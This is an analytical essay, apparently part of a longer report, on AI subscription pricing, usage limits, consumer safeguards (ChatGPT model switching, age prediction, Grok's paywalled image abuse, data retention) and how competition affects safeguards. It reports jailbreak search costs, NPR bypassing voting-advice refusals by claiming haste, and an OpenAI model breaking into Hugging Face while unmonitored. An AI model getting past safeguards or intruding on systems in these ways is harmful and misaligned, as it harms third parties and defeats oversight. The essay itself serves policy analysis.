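In 2025, OpenAI's $200 Pro plan included unlimited access to specific models, according to Futurism. OpenAI now sells Pro in three sizes. In late October 2026, it doubled the allowances for its programming tool Codex and for ChatGPT Work on all three, and on its Business Premium plan. 凤凰网's *Claude官宣取消5小时限额！ChatGPT负责人：最好宣布28天重置期* (2026), a Chinese news report, treats this and Anthropic's change the next day as competition for subscribers. Doubling the limits at once suggests that a shortage of computing was not the only reason for them, unless OpenAI had just added a lot of capacity.

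In early November, no Google subscription offered general access to the company's most capable model. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October and gave it first to selected cybersecurity defenders, while most developers could use only Gemini 4 Argon. Starting with defenders suggests that Google was concerned about safety, though a slow release also saves capacity. Anthropic, by contrast, sells Fable 5.2 to anyone and includes it in personal plans from $100 a month.

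### What a long task costs

An agent working on a long task sends the model its whole history at every step, and the model reads most of it from a cache of processed input. According to Anthropic, cache reads normally cost 10% of the input price, so they cost $1.00 per million tokens on Fable 5. Anthropic cut the rate to 2.5%, or $0.25, with Fable 5.1, and charges $0.20 on Fable 5.2.

Suppose an agent takes 250 steps to fix a fault in a large program. Each step adds 1,600 tokens to its history, 600 written by the model and 1,000 returned by its tools. By the end, the history is 400,000 tokens long and the model has re-read about 50 million tokens in total. The table includes Opus 5.5 for comparison.

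| | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-reading 50 million tokens | $50.00 | $12.50 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Storing 400,000 new tokens | $5.00 | $5.00 | $4.00 | $2.00 |
| Writing 150,000 tokens | $7.50 | $7.50 | $6.00 | $3.00 |
| Total | $62.50 | $25.00 | $20.00 | $15.00 |

Without a cache, the re-reading alone would have cost $500 on Fable 5.

The change from Fable 5 to 5.1 makes this task 60% cheaper. Anthropic estimated smaller savings of 25% for typical work and up to about 45% for work that relies heavily on agents, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*. A 45% saving means re-reading made up 60% of the old bill. In the example it made up 80%, because the agent writes so little at each step.

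The cut also changes which model is the better buy. Fable 5.2 costs twice as much as Opus 5.5 for new input and output but the same for re-reading, so this task costs only a third more with Fable. Fable can be cheaper if it needs fewer attempts. On FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test, Fable 5.2 averaged $6.72 a task at its High effort setting, while Opus 5.5 cost $12.82 at its Max setting for nearly the same score, according to Franzen. But Fable at Max cost $44.70 a task and scored lower than at the next setting down.

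Constellation Research attributes the price cut to competition from open models and from Google, OpenAI, SpaceX and Meta. That is plausible, since the cost of re-reading stored text probably didn't fall by three quarters in the three months between the two models.

Anthropic bills usage credits at API rates, so these prices determine how much Pro subscribers can afford to use Fable. On Fable 5.2, the task in the example would cost them as much as a month of Pro.

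### Whether limits make the product safer

Usage limits cap how much a customer can use a model, so they can help only against attacks that require heavy use. Someone who wants a single dangerous answer about a pathogen may need only a few thousand tokens, which any paying customer can afford.

Usage limits also do little to stop an attacker from searching for a jailbreak. Suppose the attacker in the earlier example, who tries 300 variations of a prompt, uses 1,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens per attempt. All 300 attempts would fit within one minute's allowance on the lowest standard API tier for Fable, and they would cost at most $7.50 at Fable 5.1's prices. Limits matter more once the attacker has found a jailbreak and wants to use it at scale, because they slow the attacker down and give Anthropic, which also looks for patterns of misuse after the fact, more time to notice.

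The spending cap is more useful against distillation than the per-minute limits. The Moonshot AI campaign described earlier involved more than 3.4 million exchanges. If each had 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, repeating the campaign on Fable 5.1 would cost $204,000. An attacker would need more than 400 accounts on the lowest standard tier, each with a $500 cap, to finish within a month. Each extra account requires another sign-up and payment method, which might expose the attacker.

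A well-funded attacker can avoid much of this by paying more. Anthropic automatically moves customers to higher tiers as they build a history, and one account on the highest standard tier could make almost all of those exchanges in a month. For a company that trains frontier models, $204,000 is a small expense. Above that tier, the attacker has to deal with Anthropic's staff, which is a better obstacle than the price.

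Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said on 22 July that Moonshot had built its Kimi K3 model by distilling Fable 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute replied that the few weeks since Fable's release were too short to collect the data, train a model and release it. Usage limits add little to Hancock's argument. Under Fable's per-minute request limit alone, a single account on the lowest tier could make 3.4 million short requests in about 14 hours, and an attacker with enough accounts could get around the other limits.

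Usage limits work best against account sharing. Ten people who share an Ultra account have to divide one weekly allowance, so they gain little over buying cheaper plans of their own. Discouraging sharing mainly protects Anthropic's revenue, but it also helps safety somewhat, because Anthropic can more easily spot unusual behaviour on an account, or ban the person responsible, when only one person uses it.

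Lower metered prices can also help attackers. An agent that breaks into a network re-reads its history just as one that fixes a program does, so cheaper caching lowers its costs too.

### Notice and refunds

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it promised to tell subscribers about changes "ahead of time", but it often gave them very little notice. Android Authority (2026) reported that on 7 July Anthropic extended subscription access to Fable only hours before the deadline. By 18 July it had announced the permanent terms, which took effect two days later. Android Authority's *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all* (2026) welcomed the end of the uncertainty. The July extensions gave customers more access than they expected, but anyone who had already bought credits or changed plans because of a deadline had done so too early.

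Pro subscribers and holders of standard Team seats could claim a one-time $100 credit when they lost Fable. They could spend it on any model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 one-time free credits promotion*. At Fable 5's prices, the credit would have covered one task like the example above, with $37.50 left over.

Customers can also misread what a plan includes. Notebookcheck pointed out that when Fable 5.1 came out, every paying customer saw it in the model list with a "New" badge, but Pro subscribers had to pay extra to use it. Anthropic's Ultra plan used to be called "Max 20x", which the company's help pages explained as 20 times Pro's usage per session. The weekly allowance did not change with the new name, and Anthropic now describes it as ten times Pro's.

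Google's customers had a similar complaint. A subscriber to its Ultra plan noticed that Claude models in Antigravity, Google's programming tool, would not refresh for more than two days, although the plan's description promised "No weekly rate limit". Another user then reported that Google had changed the wording to "Highest weekly rate limits", according to the forum thread *Why is “No weekly rate limit” no longer true?*

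In *What is the Max plan?*, Anthropic reserves the right to add weekly, monthly or other limits at its discretion and doesn't promise subscribers uninterrupted service. It describes its API limits as the most a customer may use, with no guaranteed minimum.

Customers who buy usage credits risk losing what they paid for. Anthropic doesn't refund credits if the customer cancels the subscription, and they work only with a paid plan, according to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*. Customers who delete their account also lose their credits. There are exceptions for fraud, local law and some moves to a business account. Credits bought before 7 December 2026 never expire, but those bought from that date generally expire after 12 months. Anthropic says it will show the expiry date before each purchase and send an email before the credits run out.

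## Safety restrictions in consumer subscriptions: ChatGPT, Claude and Grok

A bank can negotiate with Anthropic over how long the company keeps the bank's data, but someone who pays $20 a month for ChatGPT or Claude can only accept the standard terms, change the settings the company offers, or cancel. Consumer apps also have some restrictions that business products lack, because their users include children and people in distress, and the seller usually knows little about individual users.

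### When ChatGPT changed the model

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had chosen. Reasoning models work through a problem before answering. OpenAI said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that its tests showed these models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

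By late September OpenAI was testing the system, and users of GPT-4o reacted strongly. OpenAI had withdrawn the older model when it launched GPT-5 in August, then restored it after complaints from paying subscribers, some of whom preferred its warmth and conversational style. But GPT-4o also had a record of flattering its users. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update that had made the model overly agreeable, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

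Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained the system only after the complaints had spread. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Turley said ChatGPT might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". The switch applied to one message at a time, and ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked. The Decoder pointed out that this trigger was broader than acute distress. Someone writing about a divorce, for example, may be emotional without being in danger.

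Paying users objected to losing control over which model answered. Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that they could not turn off the switching and had no clear sign of when it happened. One user called the model selection menu "basically UI theater". In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a subscriber complained that they could not keep a chat on GPT-4o "even though that's what I'm paying for", and said the more filtered answers were disrupting ongoing projects.

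I think the complaint about notice is the stronger one. Disclosing the model only to users who ask doesn't help those who never suspect a switch. When Fable 5 falls back to another model in Anthropic's apps, a label names the model that answered. OpenAI announced the switching in advance, so the lack of notice is less serious than Anthropic's hidden limit on AI research, but the announcement described a narrower trigger than the one OpenAI used.

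On 3 October, OpenAI began sending sensitive messages to GPT-5 Instant if the user had chosen GPT-4o or another non-reasoning model. GPT-5 Instant was faster than the model that had previously taken over, and OpenAI had retrained it to respond better to people in distress.

### OpenAI's evidence for switching

OpenAI published its main evidence on 27 October 2025 in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. Mental health clinicians compared answers from the updated GPT-5 with those from GPT-4o in difficult conversations, and OpenAI estimated how common such conversations were.

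| Type of conversation | Reduction in undesired answers, GPT-5 compared with GPT-4o | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 39% | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 42% | 0.15% | 0.03% |

This is good evidence for moving someone in a crisis away from GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed on what a good answer was only 71% to 77% of the time, but the differences between the models are large. The results are weaker evidence for using the broader trigger that Turley described. OpenAI chose conversations in which its models were likely to fail, so the comparison doesn't show whether GPT-5 is any better for a user who is merely sad, or who is writing a sad story.

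The three kinds of message make up at most 0.09% of the total. OpenAI's figures don't include how many messages it switched, but the company acknowledged that it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of such rare conversations. If its detector caught 90% of these messages and wrongly flagged 0.5% of all others, OpenAI would switch about 810 messages correctly and 5,000 by mistake in every million, or roughly six mistakes for each correct switch. That error rate may well be acceptable if the correct switches help prevent suicides, but it is also a reason to tell users about each switch, since most of those affected would be in no danger.

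OpenAI also had legal reasons to be careful. By March 2026 it faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). One lawsuit concerned a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, when GPT-4o was still ChatGPT's main model.

The argument about GPT-4o ended when OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. By then only paying users could choose it, so this figure understates its popularity among them. If 5% of users paid, for instance, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers.

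OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* states that GPT-4o remained available through the API. The system that switched models was part of ChatGPT, so a company could build a companion app on GPT-4o without that system. Someone who missed the model's warmth could use such an app, with whatever protection its developer had chosen to add.

### Guessing who is under 18

In January 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a system that estimates whether a ChatGPT user is under 18 and restricts the product accordingly. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*, the system uses the person's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when the person is active, and patterns of use. It may also consider the general topics of conversation.

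Since 18 August, OpenAI has automatically placed users it believes are teenagers in a separate version of ChatGPT, which it described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. This version reduces graphic violence, sexual or romantic roleplay, and content that promotes unhealthy dieting, and it limits some features. Because OpenAI updates its predictions, it can move adults to this version even if they gave a correct date of birth or have used the adult version for months.

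An adult whom ChatGPT has mistaken for a minor has to prove their age to Persona, the company that also runs Anthropic's identity checks for security customers. Depending on the country, Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government-issued identity document, or both. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says Persona deletes these within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. OpenAI then stops predicting the user's age. Accounts that OpenAI already considers adult don't show the option to verify in their settings, so adults may not be able to verify their age until they have been misclassified.

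TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that many adults wrongly flagged as minors complained mainly about having to hand over personal details because of a software error. Someone who discusses medical or legal problems with ChatGPT might reasonably not want a passport linked to the account, even indirectly. Users who decline to verify their age can keep their accounts, but the teen restrictions remain in place.

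Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often its system now mistakes adults for teenagers. In March, The Financial Times reported an error rate of about 10% in internal tests, according to The Next Web, while Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) put it above 10%. Neither report distinguishes adults mistaken for teenagers from teenagers mistaken for adults. If 100 of every 1,000 users are teenagers and the system is wrong about 10% of each group, it would put 90 teenagers and 90 adults in the teen version and ten teenagers in the adult version. Half of the people with teen restrictions would be adults, even though the system was right about 90% of users.

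OpenAI does not seem to impose these restrictions to make money. It shows no ads to accounts it thinks belong to minors, so it loses advertising revenue whenever it mistakes an adult on a plan with ads for a minor. Customers also can't remove the restrictions by buying a more expensive plan, because the restrictions depend on who the user is, as one would expect of a measure meant to prevent harm.

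Age checks were also supposed to let OpenAI give adults more freedom. 404 Media's *ChatGPT's Hail Mary* reported that in October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the mental health restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many people who had no such problems, and promised "erotica for verified adults" in December. OpenAI postponed this twice and shelved it in March 2026. Its engineers had found that models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios, its advisers feared that users would form unhealthy attachments, and some investors thought the revenue was too small to justify the risk. The age errors made these problems worse. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date in September, so adults who prove their age only regain the ordinary version of ChatGPT.

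Being mistaken for a teenager is likely to affect adult users more in future. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reported in November that ChatGPT would stop giving teenagers practical details about weapons, even if they showed no violent intent, and could end chats that were fixated on violence. These restrictions might considerably limit how an adult crime novelist could use ChatGPT if misclassified as a teenager.

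How much teenagers gain is uncertain. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published by Common Sense Media, a group that advises parents on technology, reports a test of more than 4,000 prompts before and after the August launch. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, but when testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, the parents' accounts received no alerts. The institute rated the product an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18. These results make it harder to justify the burden that age prediction places on adults, although a company still has to know who is a teenager before it can protect them.

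### Grok's paid image tools

Grok, xAI's chatbot, was built into the social network X, where users could ask its account to alter a photograph and get the result as a public reply. Around the start of 2026, many people used this to undress strangers in photographs, asking Grok to put women in bikinis or sexually explicit poses. A few of the images appeared to depict children. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that researchers had found Grok producing thousands of non-consensual sexualised images an hour.

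On Friday 9 January, Grok began answering such requests with a message that image generation and editing were "currently limited to paying subscribers" and an invitation to subscribe. According to Communicate Online's *xAI restricts Grok image generation to paying users amid global scrutiny*, the limit applied to the Grok account on X, but the separate Grok app still generated images for free. Capacity's *Grok turns off AI image generator for most users* (2026) noted that people without a subscription could reportedly still edit images with Grok.

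Before the paywall, senior British ministers had warned that X could face heavy fines or even a block, according to eWeek's *Grok Restricts Image Generation After Backlash Over Explicit AI Imagery*. European lawmakers had called for legal action over what one described as the "industrialisation of sexual harassment", according to Reuters' *Musk's AI bot Grok limits image generation on X to paid users* (2026), and several countries had opened investigations. Regulators in Britain, the European Union and India said the paywall didn't go far enough, according to Smartprix's *xAI Limits Grok Image Generation on X to Paid Users* (2026).

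Five days later, on 14 January, xAI said it had taken technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. It said these measures applied to everyone on X, including premium subscribers (Bloomberg, *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People*, 2026). But Axios reported in March that users had still been able to create non-consensual sexualised images after a safety patch.

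By 23 March, xAI had also put Grok Imagine, its image and video generator, behind a subscription, citing user growth, according to LatestLY's *xAI Restricts Grok Imagine Image and Video Generation to SuperGrok Subscribers* (2026). An xAI employee said the change would last for "the near term" but gave no end date. It was the second time within three months that the company had used this restriction, the first being in response to abuse.

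### Whether payment deters abuse

The case for the January paywall is that it makes abusers easier to identify. Figueiredo (2026) pointed out in *X limits Grok image editing, generation to paying users* that only people who gave full account and payment details could now use the tool on X. Someone whose bank card is linked to a request for an illegal image may be deterred, and if not, the police can begin their investigation with those details. The paywall also removes most casual users, who were joining in because the tool was free and took one line of text.

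The paywall, by contrast, left the harmful function available to anyone who paid. At first, subscribers could still make the same requests that xAI now refused from free users, and the January message did not require them to say what they wanted the images for.

Limiting the tool to subscribers can reduce abuse while also earning the company money from it. Suppose 1,000 people use the tool to make abusive images and 50 of them already subscribe. If a tenth of the other 950 subscribe to continue, 145 abusers remain, a fall of about 85%. The company also gains 95 customers who are paying to make abusive images, which brings in $760 a month at $8 each.

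The only evidence of what happened after the change is a news report carried by LexisNexis (2026), which described a noticeable decline in explicit deepfakes from Grok. The decline is consistent with deterrence, but it would also have happened if the users who left didn't want to pay or had moved to the free app. Telling these explanations apart would require data on how subscribers behaved before and after the change, and whether abuse rose elsewhere.

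I find the traceability argument weak here for practical reasons. A name on a payment card deters people only if they expect someone to use it to trace them. A later prosecution does little for a woman whose picture is already circulating, and many of the images may not have been illegal where the person who requested them lived. X could also have identified more abusers by checking accounts without charging a fee, as OpenAI does to verify age. Traceability also does nothing while the same tool is free in another app.

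Requiring payment makes some sense as an addition to a content block, because blocks fail and payment helps identify who got past them. It was a poor safeguard on its own. Vetted access to security models also gives some customers a dangerous ability, but they have to show a legitimate need for it, and it's hard to think of a legitimate need to undress a stranger in an image.

### How long Claude keeps a subscriber's conversations

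Anthropic's most important change for consumers came on 28 August 2025, when it announced new data terms for individual Claude users on free and paid plans. Anthropic had generally not trained its models on these users' conversations. Under the new terms, it would do so if users allowed it, and would keep their conversations for up to five years. It kept the existing 30-day retention period for users who did not allow training.

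To keep using Claude, existing users had to choose whether to allow training by 28 September, a deadline later extended to 8 October. The switch that allowed training was on by default, so anyone who clicked "Accept" without reading the notice agreed to it. The new terms covered new conversations and old ones that the user resumed. Users can still change the setting, or delete a conversation to keep it out of future training, but Anthropic can't remove the conversation's effect on models already trained on it.

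Anthropic gave two reasons for keeping conversations for five years instead of 30 days. A model can take two years to develop, and the company wants its training data to stay consistent during that time. Older conversations also help it improve the classifiers that detect misuse.

The second reason is true, but it can't explain why the retention period depends on a training setting. Someone planning to misuse Claude can turn training off and have ordinary conversations deleted after a month. If Anthropic needed five years of records to catch such people, it would need them for everyone. The five-year period looks mostly like a way to get training data, with some benefit to safety. Anthropic's rules for flagged conversations look more like a safeguard, because users can't opt out of them. If the classifiers flag a conversation as a violation, Anthropic may keep it for up to two years, whatever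 training setting the user chose.

Individual subscribers can't buy zero data retention (ZDR) at any price. Anthropic grants it only to organisations, after reviewing each one, and the cost of a review is probably one reason it excludes individuals. If a review took an hour of someone's time at $50, it would cost as much as a Pro subscription brings in over two and a half months. Anthropic also knows much less about a subscriber than about a bank with a contract, so it depends more on its records to find out who is misusing the product.

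The app also makes zero data retention (ZDR) harder to offer, because people expect to open Claude on their phone and find the conversation they started on a laptop, which requires a stored copy. That's presumably why ZDR doesn't cover Claude's chat app even for companies. Anthropic could offer a mode that stores nothing, but a consumer who wants to be sure of that today has to run an open-weight model on their own computer.

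### The same model in an app and through an API

Customers may get different protection when they use Claude in Anthropic's app than when they use the same model through another developer's software. Anthropic writes the system prompt, decides which tools the model can use and sets the defaults in its own app, but developers do much of this themselves when they build on the API.

This became a public dispute shortly before the American midterm elections in November 2026. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had commissioned a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools on questions that voters commonly type into Google. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that in an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong, and 5.9% could have misled a voter into, for example, missing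 a deadline. Claude did worst, with errors in one in three answers, compared with one in ten for ChatGPT. For one Michigan district, Claude gave registration deadlines that were later than the real ones.

When NPR reported the findings on 2 November, Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because the researchers had done part of their work through an API. The nonprofit said it had checked internally and found Claude's API and web answers comparable, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's report.

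Anthropic's explanation is plausible. It had recently changed Claude's default instructions on Claude.ai to improve its replies to people asking for voting advice, and API customers have to write similar instructions themselves. An app that searches the web is also more likely to find a changed deadline than a model answering from its training. But Anthropic said only that safeguards "may" have been missing. It would have had to run the same questions through the app to show that the safeguards made a difference. The nonprofit says it ran roughly that test and found little difference.

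Both accounts are troubling for voters. If the nonprofit is right, people using the app got similar errors. Anthropic's account would mean that the errors reached people through other companies' products, where voters may not know that Claude wrote the answer. A developer building a voting guide on the API would have had to know that the safeguards were missing and then add them.

A test by NPR suggests that chatbots' restrictions on voting advice were not very firm. Posing as a liberal, a conservative and an independent voter, NPR asked five chatbots whom to vote for in several New York races. All five declined at first, and Grok said that it couldn't and wouldn't tell the user whom to vote for. NPR got past most of the refusals by saying that the user was in a hurry. Within two or three prompts, Claude, ChatGPT, Meta AI and Grok (which by then belonged to SpaceX) had listed candidates for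 the liberal and conservative users to consider. Only Gemini refused throughout the test.

Anthropic said that Claude's lists were responses to the criteria in NPR's prompts, and that in one week in September about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude included a request for whom or what to vote for. OpenAI objected that NPR had set out to get a particular response and that most voters don't use ChatGPT that way. NPR used only a few prompts, so its test can't show how often this happens. Still, an ordinary voter might say they are in a hurry, and if that is enough to get past a safeguard, doing so takes no skill.

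## What competition does to safeguards that customers dislike

A customer who dislikes one AI company's safeguards can usually try another company's model within minutes. How worrying this is depends on whether companies keep that customer by dropping the safeguard or by finding a version of it that people mind less.

### Whether Fable is a damaged good

Manufacturers may deliberately damage part of their output to charge different buyers different prices (Deneckere and McAfee, 1996, *Damaged Goods*). Sharp, for example, sold two versions of a DVD player and hid a control on the lesser one (McAfee, 2007, *Pricing Damaged Goods*).

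Suppose ten security firms would each pay $100 for an AI model, or $50 for a version that refuses security work. Ten schools would each pay $40 for the full model or $35 for the restricted one. A seller with only the full model earns the most by charging $100, which brings in $1,000 from the security firms and nothing from the schools. If it also sells the restricted version at $35, the schools buy it. The seller then has to cut the price of the full model to $85 to keep the security firms from switching to the cheaper version, but its revenue still rises to $1,200. The security firms pay less than before, and the schools get a model they wouldn't otherwise have bought. Deneckere and McAfee noted that damaging a product can leave nobody worse off in this way.

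McAfee proved that selling a damaged version is unprofitable when every buyer values it at the same fraction of the full product. If the schools, like the security firms, valued the restricted model at half as much as the full one ($20 in the schools' case), the seller could charge at most $70 for the full model and $20 for the restricted one, and would earn only $900.

Fable's safeguards matter far more to virologists and penetration testers than to ordinary programmers, and that difference could make such a strategy profitable. But the theory fits badly, because Mythos costs the same as Fable and customers can't pay to move from one to the other. It fits OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Cyber better, because that model cost more than GPT-5.6 Sol, although customers couldn't get access to it just by paying either.

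### The race argument

The more common worry is that competition weakens safeguards. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ, and each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is the teams' "enmity" towards each other.

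When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning rather than having a rival win is worth *s* times *e*. With *n* teams, lowering safety also adds ε/*n* to the risk of disaster, from the cases where the team would have won anyway. The expected gain and the added risk balance at a safety level of *s* = μ/(*en*), or at full safety if μ/(*en*) is above 1.

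With μ at 1 and enmity at its maximum of 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Under the same conditions, each of five teams chooses one fifth, and the chance rises to 80%. If there are two teams and enmity falls to one half, both choose full safety. If two teams at full enmity know their own capabilities, or each other's, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%.

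This race has one winner, but OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers every month. A simpler, invented game is closer to their situation. Two firms each decide whether to be strict or lenient about a safeguard, and the table shows one firm's profit.

| The firm's choice | Intrusive safeguard, rival strict | Intrusive safeguard, rival lenient | Milder safeguard, rival strict | Milder safeguard, rival lenient |
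|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10 | 6 | 11 | 9 |
| Lenient | 13 | 8 | 10.5 | 8 |

With the intrusive safeguard, a firm earns more by being lenient whatever its rival does: 13 instead of 10 if the rival is strict, and 8 instead of 6 if the rival is lenient. Both firms therefore end up lenient and earn 8 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had stayed strict. With the milder safeguard, a strict firm loses fewer customers, so strictness earns more whatever the rival does, even if neither firm has become more public-spirited.

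Anthropic's retreat on data retention had mixed results. Competition with OpenAI helped produce monitoring that customers minded less, but for months eligible customers could use Fable without any stored records, even though Anthropic had called such records essential for detecting some attacks.

Some safeguards cost the seller money but go unnoticed by customers. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI introduced monitoring that checks every token a model processes and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing required. A rival with the same machines could skip it and do about 20% more training.

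OpenAI made the monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models and for all use of Astra with tools. It also paused training for about two weeks. So a company will sometimes accept a large competitive disadvantage on its own, but OpenAI did so only after one of its models had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

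### Safety policies that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets out the safeguards the company requires for models that could contribute to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information showing that they are.

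OpenAI's reason is that a careless release elsewhere raises the risk for everyone, so its own safeguards prevent less harm. This argument has some merit. If a rival's model will write the same exploit for anyone who asks, a refusal from ChatGPT mostly inconveniences honest people. Anthropic made a similar argument about the Fable jailbreak, pointing out that weaker models could find the same flaws.

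The clause had drawn criticism by the day after OpenAI published it (Fortune, 2025). Its main weakness is that the least careful developer could set the standard for the rest. Suppose safeguards were scored from 0 to 100 and OpenAI required 80. If a rival released a dangerous model with safeguards scoring 40, OpenAI could drop to 41 and still be more protective than the rival. OpenAI wrote the condition about overall risk to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met. If several companies had such a clause, each might correctly conclude that its own change added little risk, even though the changes together added a lot.

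A conditional promise can also discourage leniency. In the game with the intrusive safeguard, a firm is tempted to be lenient because it expects to earn 13 while its rival stays strict. If the rival also becomes lenient after one quarter and stays lenient, the firm earns 13 once and 8 every quarter after that. Staying strict is then better for any firm that values the next quarter's profit at more than 60% of this quarter's. This works only if the rival can see the leniency and is willing to match it. OpenAI has promised to remain stricter than a lenient rival, so its threat is weaker than the one in the game.

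The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still seems to be in force. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023. When it applied the framework to Astra on 1 September, it linked to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework for its newer training practices.

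Anthropic made a broader change in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause if a model became too capable for the safeguards in place. In the revision, Anthropic turned many of the strictest measures from its own promises into recommendations for the whole industry. It argued that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful ones will set the pace. It also committed to regular risk reports, and in one of these it later disclosed the missing biology classifiers on its feedback platforms.

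Anthropic's argument is close to the race argument, in which a firm earns the least if it alone keeps strict safeguards. But a promise to be careful only if others are careful too protects the public least when competition is most intense. Risk reports make up for some of this by letting outsiders see when a company's safeguards have weakened, but they can't make the company stop.

Still, the weaker promise did not immediately lead to weaker safeguards in Anthropic's products. Four months after the revision, the company launched Fable with what were almost certainly the strictest filters on any frontier model and a data retention rule that it expected to hurt sales.

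### Whether safety sells

Business customers often insist on security, so the premise of the race argument, that customers prefer the lenient product, is too simple for them. But they mostly have their own security in mind. A bank that pushes an AI company to encrypt its records is protecting itself, whereas a classifier that blocks help with biological weapons mainly protects people who have no part in the sale.

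Suppose such a classifier spares the public $1 million a year in expected harm and costs customers $200,000 in lost time. It is worth having, but the customers would pay up to $200,000 a year to get rid of it. Economists call this an externality, the main reason to doubt that the market will reward safeguards against misuse. The two kinds of safety can even conflict. The buyers who objected most to Anthropic's retention rule included banks, hospitals and law firms, which have some of the highest standards for protecting data.

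Procurement rules can make safety a condition of sale. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework draws on ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems, and on the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency. A buyer can write standards like these into a contract, which favors sellers that meet them. But these standards mostly cover how a company manages risk, so a seller could meet them and still offer a fairly permissive model.

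A powerful buyer can also press a company to loosen its safeguards, as the Pentagon did when it labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic lost a government customer because of its limits on military use, and the label could deter the Pentagon's other suppliers from buying from Anthropic too.

Sales are hard to interpret because buyers also care about what a model can do and what it costs. In July, Anthropic had trouble meeting demand for Fable despite its filters. A strong product can evidently sell well with strict safeguards, but the safeguards may not have helped to sell it. Mowshowitz's remark about Fable's low adoption suggests instead that safeguards deter buyers, but capability or price could also explain low adoption. Vetted access is the most convincing case of a safeguard with some appeal to customers, since at least one security vendor publicised its admission to Anthropic's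 programme. However, admission gave the vendor a way around the ordinary restrictions.

AI companies could measure how false positives affect their sales. When Anthropic narrowed its biology classifier in August, customers who had often been diverted to Opus got many more answers from Fable. Anthropic could compare their spending before and after the change with that of similar customers whose work the classifier had never affected. If the biology customers' spending rose faster, the difference would be a reasonable estimate of the revenue lost to false positives. This estimate would be more useful than complaints on social media, which come mostly from people a safeguard annoys and rarely from those it protects.

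### Rules for every seller

If a strict firm loses customers to lenient rivals, a rule that covers every firm prevents much of that loss. In the game with the intrusive safeguard, a fine of more than 3 for leniency makes strictness the better choice. If regulators catch only half of the violations, the fine has to be more than 6.

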